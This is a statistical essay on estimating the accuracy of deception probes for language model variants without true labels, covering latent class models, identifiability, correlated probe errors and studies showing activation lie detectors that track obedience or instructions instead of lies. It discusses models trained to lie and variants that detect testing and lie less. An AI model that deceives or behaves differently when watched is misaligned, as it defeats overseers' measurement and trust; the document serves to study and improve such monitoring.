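Three probes can return eight patterns of verdicts. The proportions of these patterns add up to 1, which leaves seven known quantities for seven unknowns, namely the prevalence and two error rates per probe. Two probes give only three known quantities for five unknowns, so different values of the unknowns can produce the same proportions. For example, the activation probe and the scenario test would return the same proportions of verdicts if 24% of the variants were deceptive, the activation probe were perfect, and the scenario test had a true-positive rate of 0.60 and a false-positive rate of 0.23.

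Statisticians call a model with unobserved groups a latent class model. Stanghellini and Vantaggi (2013), in *Identification of discrete concentration graph models with one hidden binary variable*, prove that the two-group version is identified if and only if there are at least three observed variables, provided each is related to the group. Their result leaves one ambiguity, called label swapping. Swapping the names of the two groups changes the prevalence to 0.8 and reverses the sign of every J. The product of two J values stays the same, and in the third moment the sign change in J₁J₂J₃ cancels the one in 1 − 2π. The same verdicts therefore also fit the case where 80% of the variants are deceptive and all three probes flag honest variants more often than deceptive ones.

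Pepe and Janes rule out the mirror-image solution by assuming that each test does at least as well as chance. As with the sign of a loading, the team needs this assumption for only one probe, but it should choose that probe carefully. If it chose the questionnaire and deceptive variants described themselves as more honest than honest variants did, the whole solution would be reversed.

### Two probes and two populations

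A second population can replace the third probe. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) considers two tests given to two populations. Each population supplies three known quantities, for a total of six. There are also six unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates) if the tests have the same error rates in both populations. The prevalences must differ, and the tests must err independently within the diseased and healthy groups.

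Suppose the team makes a second batch of variants with more lying in the training data, and 60% of them are deceptive. The activation probe flags 24% of the first batch and 52% of the second, and the scenario test flags 32% and 56%. These rates rise by 0.28 and 0.24, and each rise equals that probe's J multiplied by d, the difference in prevalence between the batches. The covariance between the two probes' results is 0.0672 in the first batch and 0.1008 in the second. Dividing each covariance by 0.28 × 0.24 cancels J₁J₂ and leaves π(1 − π)/d², which is 1 in the first batch and 1.5 in the second. The only prevalences that satisfy both equations are 0.2 and 0.6, or their mirror image, 0.8 and 0.4.

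Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, with 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. The estimated prevalences were 2.7% and 71.7%. According to the model, the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. These rates agree well with the 3.0% and 3.3% that the sanatorium study had reported among 362 patients whose disease a bacterial culture had confirmed. But the example was easy, because the prevalences were so far apart that treating the Mantoux test as error-free gave similar error rates for the Tine test. Hui and Walter thought independence was reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but two skin tests do not fit that description well.

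For fine-tuned variants, equal error rates across batches may be the harder condition to meet. Training the second batch more on lies could produce more deceptive variants and also make them lie more blatantly, so a probe would catch a larger share of them than in the first batch. If the error rates can differ between batches, each batch adds five unknowns but only three known quantities, so adding batches doesn't help.

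### More groups and graded scores

The team might want to separate honest variants from those that lie outright and those that mislead by omission. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene's 1979 model covers such cases by giving each rater a table of probabilities, with one row per true group and one column per possible verdict. Researchers often fit latent class models with the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Starting from guessed error rates, it computes the probability that each unit belongs to each group. It then recalculates the prevalences and error rates, weighting every unit by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. At the true rates in the two-group example, a variant that all three probes flag has a 98% probability of being deceptive. If only the activation probe flags it, the probability is 18%.

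By a theorem of Joseph Kruskal, the distribution of verdicts determines three such tables and the prevalences, up to label swapping, if the tables' Kruskal ranks add up to at least 2r + 2, where r is the number of groups. The Kruskal rank of a table is the largest number k such that any k of its rows are linearly independent. For two groups, a total of 6 is enough. A yes/no probe's table has rank 2 if its J is not zero, so three informative probes are enough, as before.

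Three groups require a total of 8, and three yes/no probes can contribute only 6. The team could let each probe return "honest", "lie" or "omission", which raises the possible total to 9. Or it could use five yes/no probes and treat each of two pairs as a single probe with four possible verdicts, for a total of 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, use this kind of grouping to show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no variables are enough for r groups, where the brackets mean rounding up. The result holds for almost all error rates and assumes that the researcher knows r.

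Four yes/no probes are not enough to identify a model with three groups, even though they give 15 known quantities for 14 unknowns. The possible distributions of verdicts have only 13 dimensions, too few to determine all 14. Allman and colleagues point to an example of this by Leo Goodman.

Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, apply the same principle to a classifier's graded scores to estimate its average loss (a penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions) on new, unlabeled data. They assume that the input splits into three parts that are independent within each true class, and that the loss is a sum of one term from each part plus a term that does not depend on the true class. The method averages products of the parts' scores, two and three at a time, and uses these averages to solve for the average score that each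 part gives to each class, for each true class. It then labels the true classes in the way that gives the lowest loss, which Steinhardt and Liang call the "optimistic risk". This equals the true loss if the classifier is at least roughly aligned with the right labels.

Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits. Each test image interleaved the pixels of three pictures of the same digit, so the three parts were independent by construction. The estimates stayed accurate even when the test images were much dimmer than the training images. This confirms that the algebra works when the parts are independent, but real inputs rarely guarantee independence. There may be several ways to write a 4, for instance, and an unusual 4 would affect all three parts. The method can allow for such subgroups if the scores are detailed enough to tell them apart. Steinhardt and Liang leave open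 whether it can work when the parts remain dependent.

### Dependence that the verdicts cannot reveal

As in the linear case, three probes leave no degrees of freedom to test independence. Pepe and Janes show how wrong the model's estimates can be, using three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true hearing status was known. They fitted the model without the true labels, then compared its estimates with the true values.

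| | Estimated without labels | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of hearing impairment | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| True-positive rates of the three tests | 0.84, 0.76, 0.90 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.75 |
| False-positive rates of the three tests | 0.13, 0.13, 0.31 | 0.40, 0.36, 0.54 |

The estimated J values lie between 0.59 and 0.71, and the true ones between 0.21 and 0.27. Among the 207 subjects who tested positive on all three tests, the model's estimated probability of impairment was 99%, but only 63% were impaired. Even among people with the same hearing status, the tests agreed more often than independent tests would, and this extra agreement inflated the model's estimates of their accuracy. Pepe and Janes therefore caution strongly against using latent class analysis with only three tests.

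Four probes give 15 known quantities for 9 unknowns, so a team can test whether the probes err independently. If they don't, the team has to choose a model of the dependence. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) describe two common choices in *Latent Class Analysis*, a study of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis. The random-effects model gives each unit a normally distributed quantity u that shifts all its verdicts together. The probability of a flag is Φ(β + σu), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and β and σ depend on the true group. The finite mixture model assumes that all tests classify some units correctly and err independently on the rest. For example, if every probe catches the half of the deceptive variants that lie crudely and 60% of the others, each probe has a true-positive rate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8.

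Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, found that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimated error rates and prevalence. They also found that with few tests, the quality of fit may not reveal the mistake, because two models can fit almost equally well but give different estimates of the tests' accuracy. Koukounari and colleagues, reviewing this research, report that the two forms of dependence are typically very difficult to distinguish with ten tests or fewer. Most teams are likely to have fewer than ten probes for one trait.

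Albert and Dodd later found that true labels for even a small percentage of cases made the estimates insensitive to the assumed dependence, according to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). For readiness to deceive, the nearest equivalent may be a few variants that researchers have trained to lie or to be honest and then examined closely. Such labels are useful only if the probes make the same kinds of mistakes on these variants as on the rest.

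### A continuous trait behind the verdicts

If readiness to deceive is a matter of degree, splitting the variants into two groups is enough to make the probes' results dependent within a group, because the most deceptive members of the deceptive group are more likely to set off every probe. The alternative is a threshold model, in which each probe has an unobserved continuous score λᵢT + eᵢ and flags the variant when that score exceeds a threshold. The trait T and the errors eᵢ are normally distributed.

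The ordinary correlation between two verdicts understates the correlation between the underlying scores. Suppose the first three probes of the running example, with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, each flag the top half of the variants. The underlying scores correlate at 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42, but the verdicts correlate at only 0.38, 0.32 and 0.28. Putting the verdict correlations into the three-probe formula gives a first loading of 0.66 instead of 0.8.

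The tetrachoric correlation corrects for this. It is the correlation two normal variables would need to produce the observed proportions of verdicts when cut at the thresholds. When both probes flag exactly half the variants, it equals sin(πr/2), where r is the ordinary correlation and π is now the circle constant. This formula turns 0.38 back into 0.56. For other thresholds, software computes the tetrachoric correlation numerically. The three-probe formula and the tetrads apply to tetrachoric correlations as they do to ordinary ones.

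The correction matters most when probes differ in strictness. If one probe flags 50% of the variants and another flags 2%, their verdicts can't correlate above 0.14, even if the underlying scores are identical. An ordinary factor analysis might then put strict and lenient probes on separate factors, as if they measured two traits. The correction assumes that the underlying scores are normally distributed. Three probes allow a limited check on this assumption, since they provide seven known quantities to fit six parameters (three thresholds and three loadings).

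*Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold model to estimate the mathematical ability of more than 80 open-source language models. The probability that model i answers question j correctly is Φ(aⱼθᵢ + bⱼ), where θ is ability, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and b is higher for easier questions. The variance of θ is fixed at 1, as in the linear case. A loading λ in the threshold model corresponds to a = λ/√(1 − λ²), so a loading of 0.8 gives a = 1.33. To apply the equation to deception, a researcher could replace questions with scenarios and correct answers with deceptive ones.

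Xu and colleagues also record the length of each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. They model the logarithm of that length with a linear one-factor equation in a second trait, speed, which may correlate with ability. They prove identifiability results for the combined statistical model and chose Φ over the more common logistic curve partly because it makes the proofs easier. On all four of their benchmarks, the more able models wrote longer chains of thought. They still assume that the answers to different questions are independent once ability and speed are fixed.

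## What correlated errors do to identification

If two probes share an error, their covariance goes up, and the three-probe formula attributes the increase to the trait. Suppose both activation probes in the running example react to terse wording, which gives their errors a covariance of 0.15. Their correlation rises from 0.56 to 0.71. The scenario test does not react to terseness, so its correlations with them stay at 0.48 and 0.42. The formula now gives

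λ₁² = 0.71 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.81,

and the first loading comes out as 0.90 instead of 0.8. The second comes out as 0.79 instead of 0.7, and the scenario test's as 0.53 instead of 0.6. These three loadings reproduce the three correlations exactly, so nothing in the fit warns the team. The two probes with the flaw look better than they are, and the one without it looks worse. If the team decided to drop its weakest probe, it would lose the only one whose errors are independent of the others.

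### The size of the bias

Write δ for the error covariance of probes 1 and 2. Their observed covariance is λ₁λ₂ + δ, which is the correct value multiplied by

1 + δ/(λ₁λ₂).

The formula multiplies the squared loadings of probes 1 and 2 by this factor and divides the squared loading of probe 3 by it. In the example the factor is 1 + 0.15/0.56, or 1.27. The next table gives the estimated loadings for other values of δ.

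| δ | Factor | Probe 1 (true 0.8) | Probe 2 (true 0.7) | Probe 3 (true 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.15 | 1.27 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 0.30 | 1.54 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| 0.35 | 1.63 | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.47 |

If terse wording raised one activation probe's score and lowered the other's, δ would be negative, which would make the scenario test look like the best of the three probes. The bias multiplies the first two loadings by the same amount, so their ratio is 8/7 in every row. The team can therefore still use the three-probe formula to determine which activation probe is better, but not how good either is.

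The same δ distorts the estimates more when the probes are weak, because λ₁λ₂ is in the denominator. If both activation probes had loadings of 0.4, an error covariance of 0.15 would give a factor of 1.94, and both loadings would be estimated as 0.56.

In the last row, the first squared loading is 0.64 × 1.625 = 1.04, which is larger than the probe's variance (a Heywood case). *Connections between single-factor analysis and graphical Gaussian models* (Salgueiro, Smith and McDonald, 2006) restates Anderson and Rubin's condition that one factor can explain the covariances of three probes unless a squared loading is negative or larger than the probe's variance.

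Only a large shared error produces such a value. In the running example, δ has to exceed 0.315 or fall below −0.358. The errors of the two activation probes have variances of 0.36 and 0.51, so a covariance of 0.315 means they correlate at 0.74. A smaller shared error, with δ between those limits, gives a perfect fit with loadings that are possible but wrong.

### What a fourth probe reveals

The questionnaire, whose errors are independent of the rest, correlates at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the other probes. The tetrad products are now

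- σ₁₂σ₃₄ = 0.71 × 0.30 = 0.213
- σ₁₃σ₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168
- σ₁₄σ₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The gap of 0.045 equals δλ₃λ₄, so the tetrad test exposes the flaw.

If the team suspects that the two activation probes have correlated errors, it can calculate each loading from three probes that include only one of these two. Probes 1, 3 and 4 give λ₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64, the true value. Probes 2, 3 and 4 give λ₂² = 0.42 × 0.35 / 0.30 = 0.49. These loadings imply a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the activation probes. The observed correlation is 0.71, and the difference of 0.15 is the error covariance.

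But the suspicion that the activation probes share errors has to come from outside the six correlations, because a rival model fits them just as exactly. It has loadings of 0.90, 0.79, 0.53 and 0.44, no shared error between the activation probes, and an error covariance of 0.06 between the scenario test and the questionnaire. A fifth probe with independent errors would distinguish the two models. Suppose the team adds human ratings with a loading of 0.4. The rival model has no shared errors among the activation probes, the scenario test and the ratings, so it predicts that their three tetrad products are equal. The products are 0.170, 0.134 and 0.134, which contradicts the rival model.

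This assumes that the team knows the correlations exactly. With 200 variants and normally distributed scores, the gap of 0.045 has a standard error of about 0.044, so the team would usually find nothing wrong. It would need about 1,500 variants to detect the gap four times out of five with a test of that one difference at the 5% level. Passing a tetrad test with 200 variants is therefore weak evidence that the errors are uncorrelated, yet a violation of this size changes the first loading from 0.8 to 0.9.

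### The odd-cycle rule

With more probes, errors can be shared in many patterns, and a drawing shows which patterns leave the loadings identified. Each probe is a dot, and a line joins every two probes whose errors are uncorrelated. A cycle is a route along the lines that returns to its starting point without passing through any other dot twice, and it is odd if it contains an odd number of dots. A connected part is a set of dots that can all be reached from one another, with no lines to the rest.

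The loadings are identified, up to sign, exactly when every connected part contains an odd cycle. This assumes that all the loadings are nonzero, and that the researcher knows which pairs of probes have uncorrelated errors and places no restriction on the error covariances of the other pairs.

The proof needs only logarithms. A pair without a line says nothing about the loadings, because its error covariance can make up any difference between σᵢⱼ and λᵢλⱼ. Each pair with a line gives the equation σᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ. Write ℓᵢ for the logarithm of the absolute value of λᵢ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum,

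ℓᵢ + ℓⱼ = log |σᵢⱼ|,

so the question becomes whether a set of linear equations has one solution. For three probes with all three lines, the left-hand sides are ℓ₁ + ℓ₂, ℓ₁ + ℓ₃ and ℓ₂ + ℓ₃. Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves 2ℓ₁, which is the three-probe formula in logarithms. *Multi-Resolution Weak Supervision for Sequential Data* (2019) sets up the same three equations for a problem in machine learning called weak supervision, in which several unreliable sources label the training data and nobody knows how accurate each source is.

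In a longer odd cycle, the researcher adds and subtracts the equations alternately while going round. Every ℓ cancels except the one at the starting point, which appears twice. For a cycle through five probes in numerical order, this gives

λ₁² = σ₁₂σ₃₄σ₁₅ / (σ₂₃σ₄₅).

With loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, the right-hand side is 0.56 × 0.30 × 0.32 / (0.42 × 0.20) = 0.64, the square of the first loading. This works even if no three of the five probes have mutually uncorrelated errors. Once one loading is known, dividing the covariance along a line by it gives the loading at the other end, and repeating this gives every loading in the connected part. The error variances and remaining error covariances then follow by subtraction.

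If a connected part has no odd cycle, its dots can be coloured black and white so that every line joins a black dot to a white one. Adding a constant to ℓ for every black dot and subtracting it for every white one leaves all the sums unchanged, so infinitely many sets of loadings fit. Leung, Drton and Hara (2015) prove in *Identifiability of directed Gaussian graphical models with one latent source* that each such part leaves exactly one quantity undetermined. This includes an isolated dot, which represents a probe whose errors correlate with those of every other probe and which therefore has no usable equation.

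For four probes, the rule gives these results:

| Pairs with correlated errors | Lines | Odd cycle | Loadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1–2–3 and others | Identified |
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 1–3–4, 2–3–4 | Identified |
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3 | 4 | 2–3–4 | Identified |
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4 | 4 | None | Not identified |
| 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3 | 3 | None | Not identified |

Both models with two correlated pairs have ten unknowns and ten moments, so counting can't distinguish them. When the pairs are separate, the four lines form a square. Alternately adding and subtracting the four equations around the square cancels every ℓ and leaves σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃, so one of the four equations is redundant. The team can use this surviving tetrad to test the model but can't determine its loadings.

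This also affects how software tests the fit. Sturma and colleagues point out that an identifiable model's dimension equals its number of parameters, which matters for goodness-of-fit tests. The dimension of the model with two separate pairs is one less than its number of parameters. A program that subtracts unknowns from moments would therefore report zero degrees of freedom and no possible test, even though the model can be tested.

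Leung and colleagues checked how often counting misleads in a related problem, where one observed variable can directly affect another. This would happen if, for example, a judge model saw an activation probe's score before giving its own rating. They used computer algebra to examine every loop-free pattern of such effects that passes the count, for up to six variables. For four variables, five of the six patterns have a finite number of solutions, and the exception is again the one with two separate pairs. For five variables, 95 of 115 do, and for six, 3,344 of 3,896 do. So about one in six or seven patterns that pass the count do not have a finite number of solutions.

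Taking absolute values discards the signs of the loadings, so they have to be recovered separately. The sign of two probes' covariance shows whether they point the same way if their errors are uncorrelated, but a large shared error can make probes with opposite loadings correlate positively. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020), another study of weak supervision, handles this by comparing each source with a third whose errors are independent of both. In the running example, both activation probes correlate positively with the scenario test, so they must have the same sign. The team needs to know one probe's sign in each connected part to work out the others.

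### Zeros in the covariance matrix or its inverse

Statisticians first found the rule for zeros in the inverse of the error covariance matrix. According to Stanghellini and Wermuth (2005), in *On the identification of path analysis models with one hidden variable*, Elena Stanghellini showed in 1997 that odd cycles are sufficient for identification. Vicard (2000) then proved, in *On the Identification of a Single-Factor Model with Correlated Residuals*, that they are also necessary. Grzebyk and colleagues (2004), in *On identification of multi-factor models with correlated residuals*, derived the condition for zeros in the covariance matrix itself, which is the version proved above. Stanghellini and Wermuth state both versions in one lemma.

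A zero in the covariance matrix means that two errors are uncorrelated, while a zero in its inverse means that they are uncorrelated once all the other errors are held fixed. The second kind of zero is useful when errors pass along a chain. For example, five activation probes might read successive layers of a network, with each probe's error partly carried over from the previous one and partly new. All five errors are correlated, so a graph that joins pairs with a zero in the covariance matrix has no lines. But the errors of any two non-neighbouring probes, such as 1 and 3, are uncorrelated once the other errors are held fixed, so a graph based on the inverse joins every such pair. This graph contains the triangle 1–3–5 and connects probes 2 and 4 to it, so the loadings are identified.

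The algebra hardly changes. The scores' inverse covariance matrix equals the errors' inverse covariance matrix minus a matrix with entries dᵢdⱼ, where each probe has one number d. Where the errors' inverse has a zero, the scores' inverse has −dᵢdⱼ, so taking logarithms works as before, and we can then convert the numbers d into loadings. Four probes in a chain would not be enough, because the lines 1–3, 1–4 and 2–4 do not form a cycle.

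The choice of version makes no difference if the errors fall into separate groups, because the inverse of a block-diagonal matrix has the same block structure. *Training Complex Models with Multi-Task Weak Supervision* (2018) uses the inverse for labelling sources that are correlated in clusters because they share data, code or heuristics.

### Two probe families and three

A probe family is a group of probes whose errors may correlate with one another but not with those of probes in other families. If the team leaves all the error covariances within each family free, the graph has lines only between probes in different families.

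With two families, every line joins a probe in one family to a probe in the other, so a route can return to its start only after an even number of steps, and there is no odd cycle however many probes each family has. With three families, one probe from each forms a triangle, and every other probe has a line to at least two of those three, so the loadings are identified even if each family has only one probe. Fifty activation probes and fifty questionnaires are therefore not enough to identify the loadings, but one activation probe, one questionnaire and one scenario test are, provided the errors of those three are uncorrelated.

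In the running example, the scenario test and the questionnaire both depend on what the variant writes, so a cautious team might put them in one family and the activation probes in another. If the activation loadings are multiplied by any constant c and the text loadings are divided by c, the covariances between the families stay the same, because cλᵢ × λⱼ/c = λᵢλⱼ. Within each family, the error variances and covariances offset the change.

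| | c = 0.8 | c = 1 (true) | c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading of activation probe 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Loading of activation probe 2 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Loading of scenario test | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Loading of questionnaire | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Error covariance, activation probes | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Error covariance, scenario test and questionnaire | −0.17 | 0 | 0.09 |

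All three columns give the same six correlations. The scenario test is the best of the four probes if c is 0.8, but both activation probes are far better than the scenario test if c is 1.2.

No weighted sum of the errors can have a negative variance, and this limits c. In the example, c must lie between 0.69 and 1.22, so the trait explains between 30% and 95% of the variance of activation probe 1. In general, the highest possible value of a loading is 1/ρ times the lowest, where ρ is the strongest possible correlation between a weighted sum of one family's scores and a weighted sum of the other's. In the example, ρ is 0.56. If it were 0.9, the highest value would be only 11% above the lowest, which might be precise enough. Adding probes to a family helps only if it raises ρ, and ten near-copies of one activation probe would barely raise it.

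If the team can defend treating the questionnaire as its own family, there are three families and five equations for four loadings. The team can then calculate each activation probe's loading from its correlations with the scenario test and the questionnaire, as it did to recover the value of 0.8. The one surplus equation is the tetrad σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃.

That tetrad cannot detect an error shared by the scenario test and the questionnaire, because it does not contain σ₃₄. Suppose the two have an error covariance of 0.10, so that they correlate at 0.40. The formula then gives λ₁² = 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.40 = 0.48, so the first loading is estimated at 0.69 instead of 0.8, and the scenario test's loading at 0.69 instead of 0.6. The team would conclude that the activation probes have an error covariance of 0.29, nearly twice the true value. Dividing the probes into families has protected the estimates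 only against errors shared within a family.

Two probes in each of the three families would give 12 cross-family covariances for estimating 6 loadings. An error shared by two probes from different families would then make a tetrad fail. For example, if the team had two scenario tests, a and b, and two questionnaires, c and d, an error shared by a and c would make σ_ac σ_bd differ from σ_ad σ_bc.

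Like a third probe, a third family has to respond to the trait. If the team has only two families, it can restrict the errors within those two, for example by attributing them to one method factor per family. *Half-Trek Criterion for Identifiability of Latent Variable Models* (Barber, Drton and colleagues, 2022) shows for a related class of models that this kind of structure can restore identification.

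### Shared errors that no covariance reveals

Some errors are shared by every probe and still satisfy every tetrad. Suppose that, besides the trait, an unobserved variable M affects the scores, with a loading of mᵢ on probe i. It has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the trait. The covariance of two probes is then λᵢλⱼ + mᵢmⱼ, and the difference between two tetrad products factorises:

σ₁₃σ₂₄ − σ₁₄σ₂₃ = (λ₁m₂ − λ₂m₁)(λ₃m₄ − λ₄m₃).

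The first bracket is zero if probes 1 and 2 have the same ratio of M loading to trait loading, and the second is zero if the same is true of probes 3 and 4. If all the probes have the same ratio, so that mᵢ = kλᵢ for some constant k, every difference is zero. The covariances become (1 + k²)λᵢλⱼ, which is what one trait would produce if its loadings were all larger by a factor of √(1 + k²).

Take k = 0.5 in the running example, with no other shared error:

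| | True loading | Loading on M | Estimated loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Activation probe 2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.78 |
| Scenario test | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Questionnaire | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.56 |

All three tetrad products equal 0.2625. The factor the team finds mixes the trait with M, and it correlates with the trait at 1/√1.25, or 0.89. Testing more variants does not help, and neither does adding probes or families that respond to M in the same proportion.

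Exact proportionality follows automatically when M changes the behaviour that the probes measure. Suppose some variants recognise that they are being tested and lie less during the test. Every probe then responds to the temporarily reduced level of deception, so the error in each score is proportional to that probe's loading on deception, just as the trait's own effect is.

The tetrads also hold if the proportion is the same for all but one of the probes, which is why they could not show that a fourth probe measured a different trait from the other three.

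Errors that are only roughly proportional are almost as hard to find. Suppose M has a loading of 0.3 on all four probes, whatever their loadings on the trait. This adds 0.09 to every correlation, and the tetrad products become 0.254, 0.251 and 0.250. With 200 variants, the largest gap between these products is less than a tenth of its standard error. If the team calculates the first probe's loading from the first three probes, it gets 0.85.

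## Why probes of a language model share errors

Probes share errors because of how researchers build them, and sometimes because of the tested model's behaviour. Two activation probes may learn from the same labels or read the same activations. Two behavioural tests may use the same judge, and a model that detects when it is being tested may behave differently in all such tests than in ordinary use.

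Most of the evidence comes from labelled responses by a single model, not from scores for many variants. A probe can do badly on such responses for several reasons, which call for different changes to the factor model. A probe that ranks lies and honest answers almost at random, with an AUROC near 0.5, is weak and should have a low loading. If several probes make the same mistakes, the factor model should include an error covariance or a method factor (an unobserved variable, separate from the trait, that affects all probes of one design). If each probe detects one type of deception but misses others, there may be more than one trait.

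### How researchers train an activation probe

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes with a common recipe. They gave a model the same factual statement twice, once after telling it to pretend to be an honest person and once after telling it to pretend to be a deceptive one. At each token of the statement, they recorded the residual stream at one layer, a vector h of several thousand numbers. They left out the last five tokens so that the probe could not detect whether the statement turned out to be true.

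Logistic regression then finds a weight for each number and a constant b, so that the sum w·h + b is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one. Researchers score a new response by computing the same sum from its activations. They can vary the pair of instructions, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens.

Of these choices, the pair of instructions matters by far the most. On Gemma 2 9B, it explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' accuracy, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%. A team that changes the layer or the facts but keeps the instructions will therefore probably get near copies of one probe. The analysis doesn't prove this, because two probes can be equally accurate and still fail on different responses.

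### Labels that fit more than one trait

If lying always coincides with some other feature in the training examples, the labels don't distinguish the two, and every probe fitted to them may detect the other feature instead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* checks eight earlier probes for such confounds. In its role-play test, the model plays a character such as a flat-earther, and the researchers insert a true and a false answer after the same instructions, so the instructions don't reveal the label. In another test, the true answer breaks the instructions and the false one follows them. For example, the model is told to write the answer to a sum in square brackets, but the correct answer appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

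The table gives the AUROC of each probe on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the training examples contrast | Role-play | Obedience |
|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, as plain text | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| The same statements, in chat format | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Facts after "honest" and "dishonest" instructions | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Facts after "honest" and "untruthful" instructions, without logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.07 |
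| Characters with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and deceptive replies | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict given information | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.66 | 0.96 |

All but one of the probes scored below 0.5 on the obedience test, most far below. Probes that were only weak would have scored about 0.5. Because truth and obedience are exact opposites in this test, an AUROC of 0.07 for truth means the probe picks out the obedient answer with an AUROC of 0.93. The exception is no better as a measure of truth, since it scored 0.20 when each role-play answer followed the instructions that had produced it and 0.00 on a test about a character's private beliefs.

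This is the clearest evidence of shared error in activation probes. It comes from responses rather than variants, but it suggests what could go wrong in the running example. If fine-tuning makes some variants less obedient, probes with this flaw will rate all of those variants as more deceptive. Suppose disobedience is unrelated to deception and has loadings of 0.4 and 0.375 on the two activation probes. It then adds 0.15 to their correlation, which is enough to raise the first estimated loading from 0.8 to 0.9.

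The researchers also trained a new probe on examples in which following an instruction means giving the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on role-play and 1.00 on obedience. The obedience score is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to separate obedience from truth, but the role-play score suggests that the confound caused some of the earlier failures. Other confounds probably remain, since on Gemma 4 31B the "Did you lie?" probe passed the obedience test and two others almost perfectly but scored 0.17 on role-play.

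Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates the problem in a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe fitted only to those conversations could measure either one. With rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of a for the true bit has an AUROC of 1 − a for the prescribed answer.

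Jayabahu used rewards to train one Gemma 2 9B model to play the game, and it lied to rivals in every test. A probe fitted to ally conversations scored 0.006 for the true bit, averaged over three training runs. Probes fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so a weak signal does not explain the first result. But the second group of probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled examples of lying, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. The game also states the bit in the prompt, and the probe may be reading a stored copy of it.

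Jayabahu compares ways of fitting one kind of probe, so it does not measure whether different probes share errors. According to the study, they could, because all probes fitted to honest conversations receive the same ambiguous labels, but they may resolve the ambiguity differently. In two models that gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for the true bit. On one version of the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B, a probe refitted to that version scored 0.080 with rivals, while a probe carried over from another version scored 0.986. Both probes were perfect on ally conversations. A team that refits its activation probes for every variant may therefore mistake differences between the fits for differences in deception.

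Instructions can also coincide with the label. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* instructed Gemma 3 models to give false answers, but the models may have answered correctly anyway in 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on examples in which the model had lied and 0.998 on those in which it apparently had not. The probe was detecting the instruction to deceive, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the lie itself. Any other probe trained on the same contrast could make the same error.

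Errors in the labels have a similar effect. A model lies only if it believes something other than what it says, and *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs they appear to contradict. Probes trained on those examples would share the mistake of treating them as lies. Probes can also share errors because they respond to the same surface cues. *Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in misalignment research, reports that published deception probes often respond to harmless sarcasm and recitation.

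### Reading the same activations

Two activation probes can share errors even if they learned from different examples, because they both read h. Let u be the part of a variant's average activations that is unrelated to deception. The probes' errors are then w₁·u and w₂·u, and their covariance is

cov(e₁, e₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of u across variants. This is zero only if the two probes weight unrelated parts of u. If u varied equally in every direction, the errors would correlate at the cosine of the angle between w₁ and w₂.

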